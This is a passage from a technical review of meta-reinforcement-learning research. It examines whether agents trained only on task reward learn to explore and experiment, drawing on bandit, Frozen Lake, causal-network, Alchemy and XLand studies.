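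Mikulik and colleagues then compared the agents' memories. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 or 0, an optimal agent needs to store only four numbers, the successes and failures on each arm, while the trained network's memory held 512 numbers. They trained a separate network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the agent still acted well using the translated memory.

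Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well, so the network's memory contained the information that the optimal agent uses. Translating in the other direction was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores unnecessary details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same information about a coin's bias, so an optimal predictor ends up in the same state after both. The network may end up in a different state after each, and the optimal agent's counts are not enough to tell which. Training does not push the network to discard the difference.

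Part of the similarity does not come from learning. In some tests, the memories of untrained networks also matched the optimal agent's states fairly closely, probably because even a random recurrent network tends to retain a record of its inputs. The trained networks differ in that they use this record to choose good actions.

The bandit agents' training included a small entropy term, so these experiments also meet only the looser standard. Mikulik and colleagues point out that in more complex tasks the network may not be able to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it.

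### What changed after 2016

RL² has become a standard baseline for newer methods. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, it works better with a more recent training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, than with the one Duan and colleagues used. This fits the conclusion that the outer loop limited its performance. But RL² has done poorly in several later tests involving simulated walking robots and robot arms. Some successors replace its recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

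Other methods train the memory separately. In VariBAD, one network learns to predict upcoming states and rewards and produces a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be in. The policy uses this distribution to choose actions. Hoppmann and Scholz report that in a simple grid world, VariBAD explored almost optimally and earned about twice as much reward as RL² early on. On a set of robot-arm tasks, however, its success rate fluctuated between 50% and 80%.

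Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested a similar design using Mikulik and colleagues' method of comparing memories. Agents that learned their memory through prediction came closer to the optimal agent's beliefs than standard RL² agents did, even on tasks where both kinds acted optimally. On harder tasks that required seeking out information, only agents with predictive training learned the optimal policy.

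To illustrate the difficulty, Kuo and colleagues used a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit. In the original, the network received each possible reward through a separate input, which Wang and colleagues say they did to make learning easier. Kuo and colleagues removed this aid, so the agent had to learn that a reward of 0.3 pointed to the third arm. Their predictive training adds a separate training signal for the memory that the policy relies on. It adds no reward for accurate predictions or for new information, so the policy still learns from task reward alone.

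## Which conditions does learned exploration need?

Training on task reward favours exploration only if the agent can use what it finds out to earn more reward. Rentschler and Roberts break this down into three conditions. The task has to recur, so that information from early episodes is still useful in later ones. The agent needs a memory that lasts from one episode to the next. Training has to credit an action for rewards in later episodes, because that is when exploring leads to more reward. They tested the conditions by weakening or removing them one at a time.

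### Removing one condition at a time

Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with Q-learning. The network learned to estimate each action's future reward, as in Ortega and colleagues' example algorithm, and the trained agent took the action with the highest estimate. They used separate discount factors within and between episodes, so setting the between-episode discount to 0 removes credit across episodes but keeps it within them.

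The experiments used a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes whose map the agent cannot see. In the bandit task, each pull counted as an episode and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In Frozen Lake, reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t, so shorter routes earned more. After every episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. The agent's memory was the stretch of recent history that the network could read, measured in tokens, the small units into which a language model divides its input.

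The scores below are scaled so that random choice gets 0 and an oracle, which already knows the best choice, gets 1. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions met (mean block length 30, memory 1,024 tokens) | 0.704 ± 0.055 | 0.670 ± 0.074 |
| Mean block length 10 | 0.509 ± 0.064 | 0.441 ± 0.070 |
| Mean block length 3 | 0.325 ± 0.082 | 0.254 ± 0.071 |
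| Mean block length 1 | 0.043 ± 0.130 | −0.050 ± 0.004 |
| Memory 256 tokens | 0.792 ± 0.054 | 0.120 ± 0.056 |
| Memory 128 tokens | 0.574 ± 0.062 | 0.047 ± 0.026 |
| Memory 64 tokens | 0.547 ± 0.060 | −0.001 ± 0.033 |
| Memory 32 tokens | −0.052 ± 0.099 | no figure |
| No credit across episodes | little change, no figure | 0.408 ± 0.089 |

Elsewhere the paper reports that the full Frozen Lake agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, but does not explain how this fits with 0.670.

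### Recurrence, and how to measure exploration

With a mean block length of 1, the bandit agent did no better than chance, but no agent could have, because the payouts changed after every pull. Thompson sampling follows the same exploration rule at every block length, yet its score fell from 0.614 to 0.092 when the mean length dropped from 30 to 3. The results therefore show that exploration earns less reward when tasks recur less, but not that the trained agent stopped exploring.

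Finding that out requires counting exploratory actions, which Lange and Sprekeler (2020) did with a simpler bandit in *Learning Not to Learn*. One arm always gave a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward stayed the same within a block but varied between blocks, following a normal distribution centred on −1. The researchers varied the width of that distribution to change how much the tasks differed from one another.

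Suppose that one pull reveals the risky arm's average exactly. That pull loses 1 on average. The agent then returns to the arm only if its average is above 0, so each later pull has an expected gain. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, that gain is 0.083, and exploring is worthwhile in blocks of at least 14 pulls. With a standard deviation of 2, blocks of four pulls are enough. With 0.5, the risky arm is so rarely the better one that the block has to last 237 pulls. In the real task, the payoffs also varied from pull to pull, so the agent needed several pulls to judge the arm and the blocks had to be longer.

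Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents on many combinations of these settings and counted how often each agent pulled the risky arm in test blocks where it was the worse choice. The agents explored roughly where they should according to the theory, and elsewhere they pulled the safe arm every time. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp, and it moved as the blocks got longer.

One experiment trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point, under conditions where exploring was slightly better than not exploring. Some explored, and others never chose the risky arm. Favourable conditions therefore do not guarantee that a particular training run will produce exploration, at least when the advantage of exploring is this small.

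A grid task produced similar results. The grid contained a small reward in a fixed place and two larger ones whose positions changed from block to block. Agents trained with short blocks walked straight to the small reward, while those trained with longer blocks searched for the larger ones. Agents also did worse when the test block was shorter or longer than their training blocks. All of these agents trained with an entropy term, which Lange and Sprekeler found important, so the results meet only the looser standard for doing without a bonus.

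### Memory is necessary but not enough

The bandit agent with a 32-token memory did no better than chance. This is expected, because an agent can't use results it has forgotten, even if it explored to get them. More memory did not always help. The agent with 256 tokens scored slightly higher on the bandit than the one with 1,024, although the confidence intervals overlap. Frozen Lake needed the longer memory because each episode takes up more tokens.

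*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes mathematically how a transformer agent can use its memory to search when it receives reward only at the end. Training shapes two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier items in its input. One head makes the agent less likely to repeat actions it has already tried, and the other detects failures and makes the agent backtrack.

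An agent can have an excellent memory and still not learn to seek out the information it needs. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separated the two abilities with a pair of mazes. In both, the agent walks down a long corridor and has to turn towards one of two possible goals at the end. In the passive version, it sees the goal's position at the start and only has to remember it. In the active version, it first has to take one step left from the start, away from the corridor, to see the goal's position.

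Transformer agents solved the passive maze even when they had to remember the position for 1,500 steps, but they failed in the active maze at 250. They could remember for that long and did reach the end of the corridor, so Ni and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was credit assignment. The step to the left doesn't affect the agent's reward until the end.

Ni and colleagues also measure this difficulty by a task's credit assignment length, which is roughly the number of steps before the best action's total reward overtakes that of the alternatives. This length is the whole episode in the active maze but only two pulls in Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit, which is partly why the bandit demonstrates exploration so clearly.

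### Credit across episodes

In Frozen Lake, removing credit across episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. The agent still had an incentive to look for the goal, because finding it earned reward in the same episode. But it no longer had an incentive to use one episode to look for a shorter route for the next, which may explain the lower score.

An earlier experiment is consistent with this. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake, with 20 to 40 episodes on each map and a memory of 4,096 tokens. The agent repeated the same task and could remember it, but training counted reward only up to the end of the current episode. The agent did poorly on new maps by itself, so Rentschler and Roberts had to start each test with random actions and phase them out over twenty episodes. The two experiments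 also differ in other ways, including the model, reward and training data, so the lack of credit for later episodes may not be the only cause.

The bandit result is harder to explain. Without credit across episodes, the network learns to estimate only the reward from the next pull, so training doesn't favour pulls for the information they bring. Yet the agent did about as well as it did with that credit.

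### Is it pseudo-Thompson sampling?

Rentschler and Roberts propose that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling, which makes a random guess at each arm's payoff and picks the highest. This method explores without placing any value on information, because an arm it knows little about will sometimes get a high guess. Q-learning, however, trains a network to estimate averages, and picking the highest average involves no random draw. They suggest that the transformer's estimates shift with the details of the history in its memory, which has much the same effect as drawing from the range of plausible payoffs. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling.

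Their evidence is that when they ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit, each time with a different random history in its memory, its choices varied at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They also point to earlier methods that explored well by acting on randomly drawn models or value estimates, but acknowledge that no theory establishes the mechanism.

A simpler possibility is that the agent was purely greedy, like the rule in Duan and colleagues' tests, which moves on when an arm's estimated payoff drops below that of an untried one. If the payout probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such an agent would average 0.33 on its second pull and 0.5 on its third, on the scale used here. Its choices would also vary at first and settle later, because its first choice is a three-way tie that any irrelevant detail in its memory could break.

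The two explanations predict different individual choices. After one success on an arm, the greedy agent always pulls that arm again. A Thompson sampler does so only half the time, because one of the two untried arms has a 50% chance of being better. Rentschler and Roberts report how much the choices varied overall, which does not distinguish between the explanations.

Research on a related kind of agent gives another reason for caution. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the best action in a task from a record of earlier play. The transformer gives each action a probability of being the best, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities, which is Thompson sampling if the probabilities are right. The agent explored new tasks although nobody had trained it to explore, and Lee and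 colleagues proved the connection to Thompson sampling under idealized assumptions.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents of this type actually use Thompson sampling. A true Thompson sampler, for instance, should give the same action probabilities when its past pulls are shuffled, because their order carries no information about fixed payoffs. The trained agents consistently failed this test, even when their performance closely followed that of Thompson sampling. These agents learned from labels showing the best action, so the result does not carry over directly to Q-learning. But it does show that an agent can match Thompson sampling's results without using its method, so pseudo-Thompson sampling remains a conjecture.

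### What the random data leave open

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on random play, which already contained every kind of early choice and its consequences, so the agents didn't have to discover exploratory behaviour themselves. The results show that a network can learn the value of exploring from such data, but not whether an agent that gathers its own data would discover it. Random play covers a three-armed bandit thoroughly but would rarely reach a distant goal in a large environment.

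Before each test, they also filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions, but they do not say whether these results came from the task the agent was about to face. If the results came from that task, the random actions had already done some of the exploring, much as in the earlier experiment with its twenty-episode warm-up. If the results came from other tasks, the agent had to explore the new task itself, but the random history may have made its first choices vary. Starting a test with an empty memory would help to settle this.

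The paper examines behaviour most directly by recording where the agent went in one Frozen Lake map over ten trials. In the first three episodes it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the one below it. Later it reached more distant squares and found the goal, while the share of steps that ended in holes fell from about 9% to 0.2%. The agent clearly learned from its experience, but it is less clear whether it sought that experience, since falling into a hole by accident is just as informative as testing one on purpose. In some trials the agent found a goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

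### Giving early episodes credit for later reward

Seven years earlier, in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried to strengthen the connection between early exploration and later reward by modifying two existing methods, RL² and MAML.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) adapts to a new task by changing the network's weights. The agent plays a few episodes, updates its weights using the results, and then plays again. The outer loop looks for starting weights from which this update works well. But the first episodes also determine what data the update has to work with, and MAML's original implementation gave them no credit for that. Stadie and colleagues' version, E-MAML, adds the missing credit:

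gradient ≈ mean[ R(τ′) × ∇ log π′(τ′) ] + mean[ R(τ′) × ∇ log π(τ) ]

Here τ and π are the agent's actions and policy before the update, τ′ and π′ are its actions and policy afterwards, and R(τ′) is the reward it earned after the update. MAML already uses the left-hand term. The right-hand term makes the agent's early actions more likely if high reward followed the update. Neither term includes the reward the agent earned during the early episodes.

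According to *ES-MAML* (2019), several research groups found that the original MAML code estimated its gradient incorrectly and so lost the credit for early episodes. Restoring that credit differs from adding an exploration bonus because it adds no reward for novelty. The objective already included the incentive to explore, but the training procedure had dropped it.

RL² does not have this gap, because it adds up reward over the whole task block. E-RL², a variant by Stadie and colleagues, instead sets the reward from the first few episodes to zero when computing the training update. The network still receives those rewards as inputs, so it can learn from them.

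The two-armed bandit from the previous section shows why ignoring early rewards could help. Over two pulls, starting with the uncertain arm B and responding to the result beat always choosing A by only 0.015. If the first pull doesn't count, the advantage rises to 0.065. Training also no longer pushes the agent towards A before it has learned to use the result from B. But the agent now has no reason to avoid losses while it explores. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* adds that ignoring early rewards gives the training algorithm less feedback, so the change is most useful when easy immediate rewards would otherwise keep the agent from exploring.

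Stadie and colleagues tested the methods in Krazy World, a grid where the agent has to work out which squares give reward, which kill it and how its controls work, all of which can change between tasks. E-RL² ended with the highest scores. E-MAML learned faster than MAML but finished at a similar level. Ordinary RL² did relatively poorly, and the researchers observed that it would find one goal and then stop exploring, although a map could contain several.

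E-MAML was also the most thorough at visiting every type of square, which is more direct evidence of exploration than its score. Stadie and colleagues say it is still open whether the extra term works by making the agent explore more. Their E-MAML settings also include a small entropy term, so they meet only the looser standard.

### Where curiosity should not appear

If exploration depends on these conditions, it should be absent where they fail. An agent with a short life has no time to benefit from what it learns, and one without memory can't benefit at all. In a world that changes too quickly, information is out of date before the agent can use it. In a world that never changes, training can build the right action into the weights. For example, a chef whose pans are always in the same cabinet can learn to open that cabinet without learning to search. Lange and Sprekeler's agents stopped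 exploring when blocks were short or tasks were too similar, which supports the predictions about short lives and stable worlds.

Agents that share what they learn may also have less need to explore individually. Suppose ten copies of an agent face the same eleven-arm bandit and can see each other's results. If each copy tries a different one of the ten candidate arms, one is certain to find the target, and all ten can pull it from then on. Each copy earns 1.4 on average on the first pull and 5 on each of the other four, for a total of 21.4. A single agent that starts with the informative arm earns 20.55 on average. No copy gives up immediate reward to gain information, so an observer watching one copy would see nothing that looks like curiosity.

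Sharing helps only with facts that hold for all the copies. A chef robot can learn from thousands of others how kitchens are usually arranged, but it still has to open the cabinets to find the pans in this kitchen.

The three conditions also apply only to exploration that a trained agent carries out using its memory. In *Demystifying The Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an algorithm that learns to reach a single goal without external reward. The algorithm's learned representation of its surroundings creates implicit rewards, which encourage it to explore until it reaches the goal and then to exploit what it knows. This behaviour arises while the algorithm is still learning, so it can emerge without a varied set of recurring tasks.

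## Do agents trained on task reward learn to run experiments?

Most of the exploration described so far is search, such as an agent looking for a goal in a maze and earning its reward by reaching it. In an experiment, the agent acts to learn a hidden property or causal relation, and the reward comes later, from a different action that depends on the answer. A robot chef is searching when it opens cabinets until it finds a pan, and experimenting when it turns each knob on an unfamiliar stove to see which burner heats up.

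The eleven-arm bandit offered a single, very simple experiment. Other researchers have given agents objects to test and causes to untangle.

### Why watching is not enough

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with an example about exercise, heart health and age. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the people in a town are young and exercise has no effect on anyone's heart. Of the young, 80% exercise and 90% have healthy hearts. Of the old, 20% exercise and 50% have healthy hearts.

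Among people who exercise, 82% have healthy hearts, compared with 58% of those who don't. Exercise looks beneficial only because most of those who exercise are young. Age is a confounder, meaning it influences both exercise and heart health and so makes them correlate.

Someone who knows everyone's age can compare young people with young people and old with old, and the difference disappears. Someone who doesn't know it can intervene, which means setting a variable from outside, for instance by deciding at random who exercises. Age then has no influence on who exercises, and 70% of each group have healthy hearts. If E is exercise, H is health and A is age, the two calculations are

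observing: P(H | E) = Σ_A P(H | E, A) × P(A | E)

intervening: P(H | do(E)) = Σ_A P(H | E, A) × P(A)

They differ only in the last term. Observation weights the age groups by how common they are among people who exercise, and intervention weights them by how common they are in the whole town.

### Poking blocks to find the heaviest

*Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Denil, Agrawal et al., 2016) introduces two tasks that an agent cannot solve by looking. In the first, the agent must identify the heaviest of four same-sized blocks whose masses change from episode to episode. At each step it can push a block or give its answer. It receives a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong answer or for failing to answer within 100 steps.

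The agent decides when to stop pushing and answer, but waiting reduces its reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, a ten-step delay shrinks the reward to about 60% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same delay shrinks it to about 90%.

Denil and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heavy block in the easiest version had an average mass of 0.91 and the other three averaged 0.09. In the hardest version the averages were 0.75 and 0.25, so the two heaviest blocks were often close in mass. With the discount factor at 0.95, agents trained on the easy version seemed to push blocks only until they found a heavy one, which takes about two pushes. Agents trained on the hard version usually made at least four pushes, enough to test every block.

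Individual agents also adjusted how long they spent on each episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent tended to take longer when the two heaviest blocks had similar masses, though the times varied a lot. It couldn't know in advance that the masses were similar, so it must have been responding to what it learned by pushing the blocks.

As a control, Denil and colleagues took trained agents and replaced each push with a random one, but still let the agents choose when to answer and what to say. The agents' answers became less accurate at all three difficulty levels, whether they saw the blocks' positions as numbers or as images, although the episodes stayed about the same length. The agents' choice of pushes therefore mattered, but some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar sequences, because the networks had learned to interpret the results of their own pushes.

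The second task used a tower of five blocks, some of them invisibly glued together. The agent had to count the separate pieces, which it could do by knocking the tower over. Trained agents solved this almost perfectly. They were faster and much more accurate when they chose their own actions than when the actions were random.

Denil and colleagues tested whether one agent had simply learned to hit the tower, wait a fixed number of steps and guess. They shortened the time between its decisions, in the extreme case from 0.1 seconds to 0.01, so that the tower took up to ten times as many steps to fall. Over most of the range of these intervals, the agent waited about as long in seconds as before and its accuracy dropped only slightly, so it was evidently waiting to see the tower fall apart.

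### Choosing which variable to change

Dasgupta and colleagues studied causal relationships rather than physical properties. Each episode used a new network of five variables, in which some raised or lowered others. One variable was always hidden, so it could act as a confounder. The agent had four steps to gather information, and at each step it could set one of the four visible variables to 5 and see what happened to the others.

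In the quiz that followed, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then chose a variable and received its value as reward. Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0. To earn more, the agent has to know which variables affect which. For example, if X normally raises Y, then a low Y usually goes with a low X. But when the environment sets Y to −5, this doesn't change X, so an agent relying on correlations would wrongly avoid X.

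The researchers tested the trained agents on 408 networks held out of training. To measure the value of intervening, they also trained agents that could pick a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5, but couldn't set it themselves. Overall, the agents that intervened did only marginally better than the agents that observed (p = 0.06). They did clearly better when the variable in the quiz shared a hidden cause with another (p = 0.00001). Intervention should help in those cases because observation alone generally can't settle them.

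Agents that learned which interventions to make also earned significantly more reward than a separate set of agents trained with random interventions throughout. This comparison is fairer than the one with the blocks, because the separate agents could learn during training how to use random data.

A much simpler habit than the tailored choices Dasgupta and colleagues describe would also beat random choice. The agents have four steps, just enough to set each of the four visible variables once. Choosing at random does this in only 9% of episodes and covers 2.7 variables on average. An agent that always went through the variables in the same order would cover all four without using any result to choose the next experiment. The block-pushing agents provide better evidence of adaptive experimenting, because what they found affected how long they continued.

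These agents also didn't give up any reward to experiment. They could not have earned reward by doing anything else during the information steps, and training penalized any attempt to answer the quiz early. Training also included an entropy term, which the researchers reduced from 0.25 to 0, so the study meets only the looser standard for training without a bonus.

### How close is this to paying for information?

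Denil and colleagues' tasks come close to rewarding information, because they reward a correct answer about the hidden property. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an agent that gives its best answer a probability p of being right expects a reward of 2p − 1, so becoming more certain of the answer raises its expected reward.

A reward for identifying the heaviest block still differs from an intrinsic bonus. The agent gets no reward for pushing a block or for learning which one is second heaviest, and a lucky guess earns as much as a careful test. By contrast, *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) adds an intrinsic bonus by giving agents extra reward for going where they are still uncertain which variables affect which, whether or not the answer is useful.

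Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz rewards information less directly, because the agent never states which variable causes which. It earns the value of the variable it picks, and causal knowledge helps it pick well. But each episode consists only of learning the network and then taking the quiz, so the agent has little to do except gather information.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults choose interventions, distinguishes two motives for learning about causes. Classic reinforcement-learning agents learn about their environment only to get more reward later, whereas the study describes causal learning as an attempt to find the true structure of the world. When correct answers are rewarded, both motives lead to much the same behaviour, so we can't tell from success on such a task which motive an agent has.

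Some newer tasks tie reward or success even more closely to knowledge. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to simulated laboratory work in which a program checks the agent's decisions. In one task, the program accepts a decision only if the data the agent has committed to are enough to settle the question, so a lucky guess fails. *CausaLab* (2026) gives an agent past measurements and a limited number of interventions, then requires both a correct prediction and a correct account of the causes behind it. These designs are good for measuring whether an agent understands what it has found, but less suitable for showing that an agent will experiment when only some other result earns reward.

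### A task that calls for experiments

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game in which the agent earns reward only for the stones it drops into a cauldron. In each episode it has twelve potions and three stones, and a stone can be worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value.

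A chemistry is the set of rules linking potions, appearances and values. It stays the same for a task block of ten episodes, then changes to another of the 167,424 possible chemistries. Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so an agent that tests one also learns about the other.

Wang and colleagues trained two strong general-purpose agents, V-MPO and IMPALA, and compared them with three hand-written players. The oracle is given the chemistry at the start. The ideal observer has to infer it, tracking every chemistry that fits its observations and planning accordingly. The random heuristic dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 or the potions run out.

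| Player | Average score per task block |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, three-dimensional game | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, three-dimensional game | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scored only about four points lower when it started without knowledge of the chemistry. V-MPO closed just 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer, and IMPALA did worse than the heuristic. V-MPO did no better in the symbolic version, where it received lists of stones and potions and needed only 20 steps per episode, so difficulties with vision or movement don't explain the poor results.

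The agents in the three-dimensional version did not learn from task reward alone, either. To score above zero, they needed early guidance from agents that had trained on a single chemistry with extra reward for each potion they used. V-MPO trained on the symbolic version without this guidance.

The agents failed even though they had enough information. Wang and colleagues calculated how many chemistries remained possible after V-MPO's actions and found that those actions had effectively revealed the chemistry. But V-MPO used about as many potions in the tenth episode as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer once it knew their effects. A model that ignored the opposite pairs also fitted V-MPO's choices better than one that used them. So V-MPO was not experimenting, because its later choices did not depend on what its earlier ones had revealed.

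To find out what was missing, Wang and colleagues added things to the agent or the task one at a time. When they gave V-MPO the true chemistry as an extra input in the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. Giving it only the list of chemistries still consistent with its observations also raised its score a lot, and it used fewer potions in later episodes. The agent could therefore act on a good summary of the evidence but had not learned to produce one.

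The researchers also improved the agent's score without giving it hidden information during the test. They trained the network to predict simple facts about the scene, such as how many small stones or red potions were present. In the symbolic version, this brought the score close to the ideal observer's, even though the network already received those facts as input. Training it to predict the chemistry helped less, perhaps because that is as hard as the game. Like the predictive training that Kuo and colleagues used, this training improved the network's representations without rewarding exploration.

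In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) replaced learning from reward with planning. They trained a transformer on a million task blocks of random play to predict what each action would lead to. Their agent used these predictions to simulate possible futures and chose the action with the highest predicted reward. It significantly outscored V-MPO on the symbolic version of Alchemy, although V-MPO had trained on a billion blocks. The planner branches on what the agent might observe next, so it can account for how testing a potion would improve later choices. Experimenting can therefore increase reward in Alchemy, even though V-MPO's training failed to find that strategy.

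*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a text version of Alchemy without training them on it and found a similar weakness. Some beat the random heuristic, but they struggled to improve from one episode to the next until the researchers prompted them to summarize their observations at regular intervals. In a simpler game, where the models only had to find which feature of an object earned reward, most chose actions that were nearly as informative as possible, so the difficulty was in combining results over time.

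*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Agents usually reached the right conclusion when researchers gave them the right evidence. But when the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown the causal network and asked only to estimate its effects, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts. This is a small sample from one model, but together with Alchemy it suggests that gathering evidence and using it are separate skills, and that an agent can have either without the other.

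### Learning to experiment by watching

All of these studies assume that an agent must act to learn how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an agent could learn by imitation instead. They wrote an expert program for networks of five variables that first changed each variable in turn to see the effects, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. A transformer agent learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings. It received no reward and took no actions during training.

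The recordings never included a network in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, the agent had to raise E in networks where D did affect it, and D was often the best variable to change. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of E.

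The agent did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments from training and testing, or let it only watch the variables. It also generalized better when its training recordings covered more network structures. The main agent learned from 1,277 structures. An agent trained on 428 generalized less well, and one trained on 195 did poorly on new structures.

In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test each of those five once and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also gave a language model, trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a game where the player must find which feature of an object earns reward. The model could then run and interpret tests in a new game where the rewarded feature had never been correct in the examples, but only if the examples included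 explanations or reasoning.

These results show that an agent can learn to experiment without being rewarded for a task. They leave open how the strategy first arises, because the researchers programmed it into the expert and the agent extended it to new cases. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that their networks were small, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies. They cite earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues in which imitation did poorly on a causal task.

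Reward may still matter for deciding how much to experiment. Denil and colleagues' agents learned when to stop pushing blocks without being shown, because delay and mistakes both reduced their reward. The expert in the five-variable task always ran five experiments, so its imitator would presumably do the same even if the answer were obvious after two. An imitator can learn to stop early from an expert that does so, but its training doesn't reward it for choosing a better stopping point than the expert's.

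To credit task reward with teaching an agent to run experiments, one has to know what the agent could do before it was trained on that reward. This is easy to establish for a small network that starts with random weights, but much harder for a language model, whose training text contains many descriptions of experiments and their results.

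## What happens when the range of training tasks is very large?

The tasks described so far were narrow enough for an agent to get by with a fixed routine, such as always pulling the eleventh arm first. A very wide range of tasks should favour a more general habit of exploring, because no single routine suits them all. A wide range also makes training harder, since most tasks drawn at random are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from.

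In two projects, DeepMind trained agents on an enormous variety of computer-generated games.

### A world of generated games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games within them. The agent has a first-person view and can carry objects such as cubes and pyramids. It also receives a coded description of its goal, which combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Most games include other players, whose goals may match the agent's or conflict with them.

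The researchers tested the agent on its first attempt at each new task, so any exploration had to be useful within two minutes. The agent also never received its reward as an input, so it had to infer from its observations whether it had succeeded.

To keep the training tasks usefully difficult, the program tested each proposed task by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acted randomly. It accepted the task only if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, the accepted tasks became harder.

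Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents in this way. Each new generation began training partly by distillation, learning to match the action probabilities of the previous generation's best agent. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The researchers judged the other tasks impossible even for a human, usually because they required the agent to put an uncooperative player somewhere or make that player hold something.

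### What the agent did when it was stuck

The evidence for experimentation comes from tasks the researchers wrote by hand. In one, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first brought all three cubes together, which left the black and yellow ones too close to each other. After about ten seconds, it looked at the result and began to rearrange the cubes. It kept looking and rearranging until, at around 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that worked. It looked again and then left the cubes alone.

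Stooke and colleagues explicitly offer experimentation as a hypothesis to explain this behaviour, but they describe a single episode and don't report how often the agent behaved this way. The agent's decision to stop seems to have depended on what it saw. It is harder to tell whether each rearrangement took account of the earlier ones, because an agent that shuffled the cubes at random until it recognised success would look much the same. The agent was also not earning any reward, so it gave up none by rearranging the cubes.

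Another episode is just as ambiguous. The agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor, but there was no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers say the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or simply had a habit of disturbing its surroundings when it was uncertain what to do.

The researchers used 30,000 episodes to test whether the network's internal activity indicated that the agent's goal was currently satisfied. It did, with at least 80% accuracy when successes and failures were weighted equally. The agent therefore had the information it needed to stop at the right moment, even without seeing its reward.

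The agent failed a task that required experimenting on another player. That player was programmed to follow the agent, and the agent would earn reward by leading the player onto a particular floor. The agent could not see the other player's goal, so it had to find out how the player responded to its movements, but it never did. After 30 minutes of extra training on an easy version of this task, the agent succeeded consistently, so it could learn the answer through training even though it had not found it by experimenting.

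### A reward for changing things

XLand has a further complication as evidence for emergent exploration. The first two generations did not train on the ordinary task reward. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with what they call self reward-play:

self reward-play reward = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the task reward at the current step and rₜ₋₁ is the reward at the previous step. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere. Under the task reward, an agent earns 1 at every step while it holds the sphere. Under self reward-play, it earns 1 for picking the sphere up and then nothing until it puts the sphere down, which earns another 1. Training also excluded everything after the next change, so the agent learned to bring about that change as quickly as possible.

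The researchers introduced self reward-play to encourage exploration. An agent that cannot see its reward takes a risk whenever it moves something, because it might already be earning reward and could lose it. Ordinary task reward can therefore teach the agent to leave things alone, whereas self reward-play rewards it for interfering with the world.

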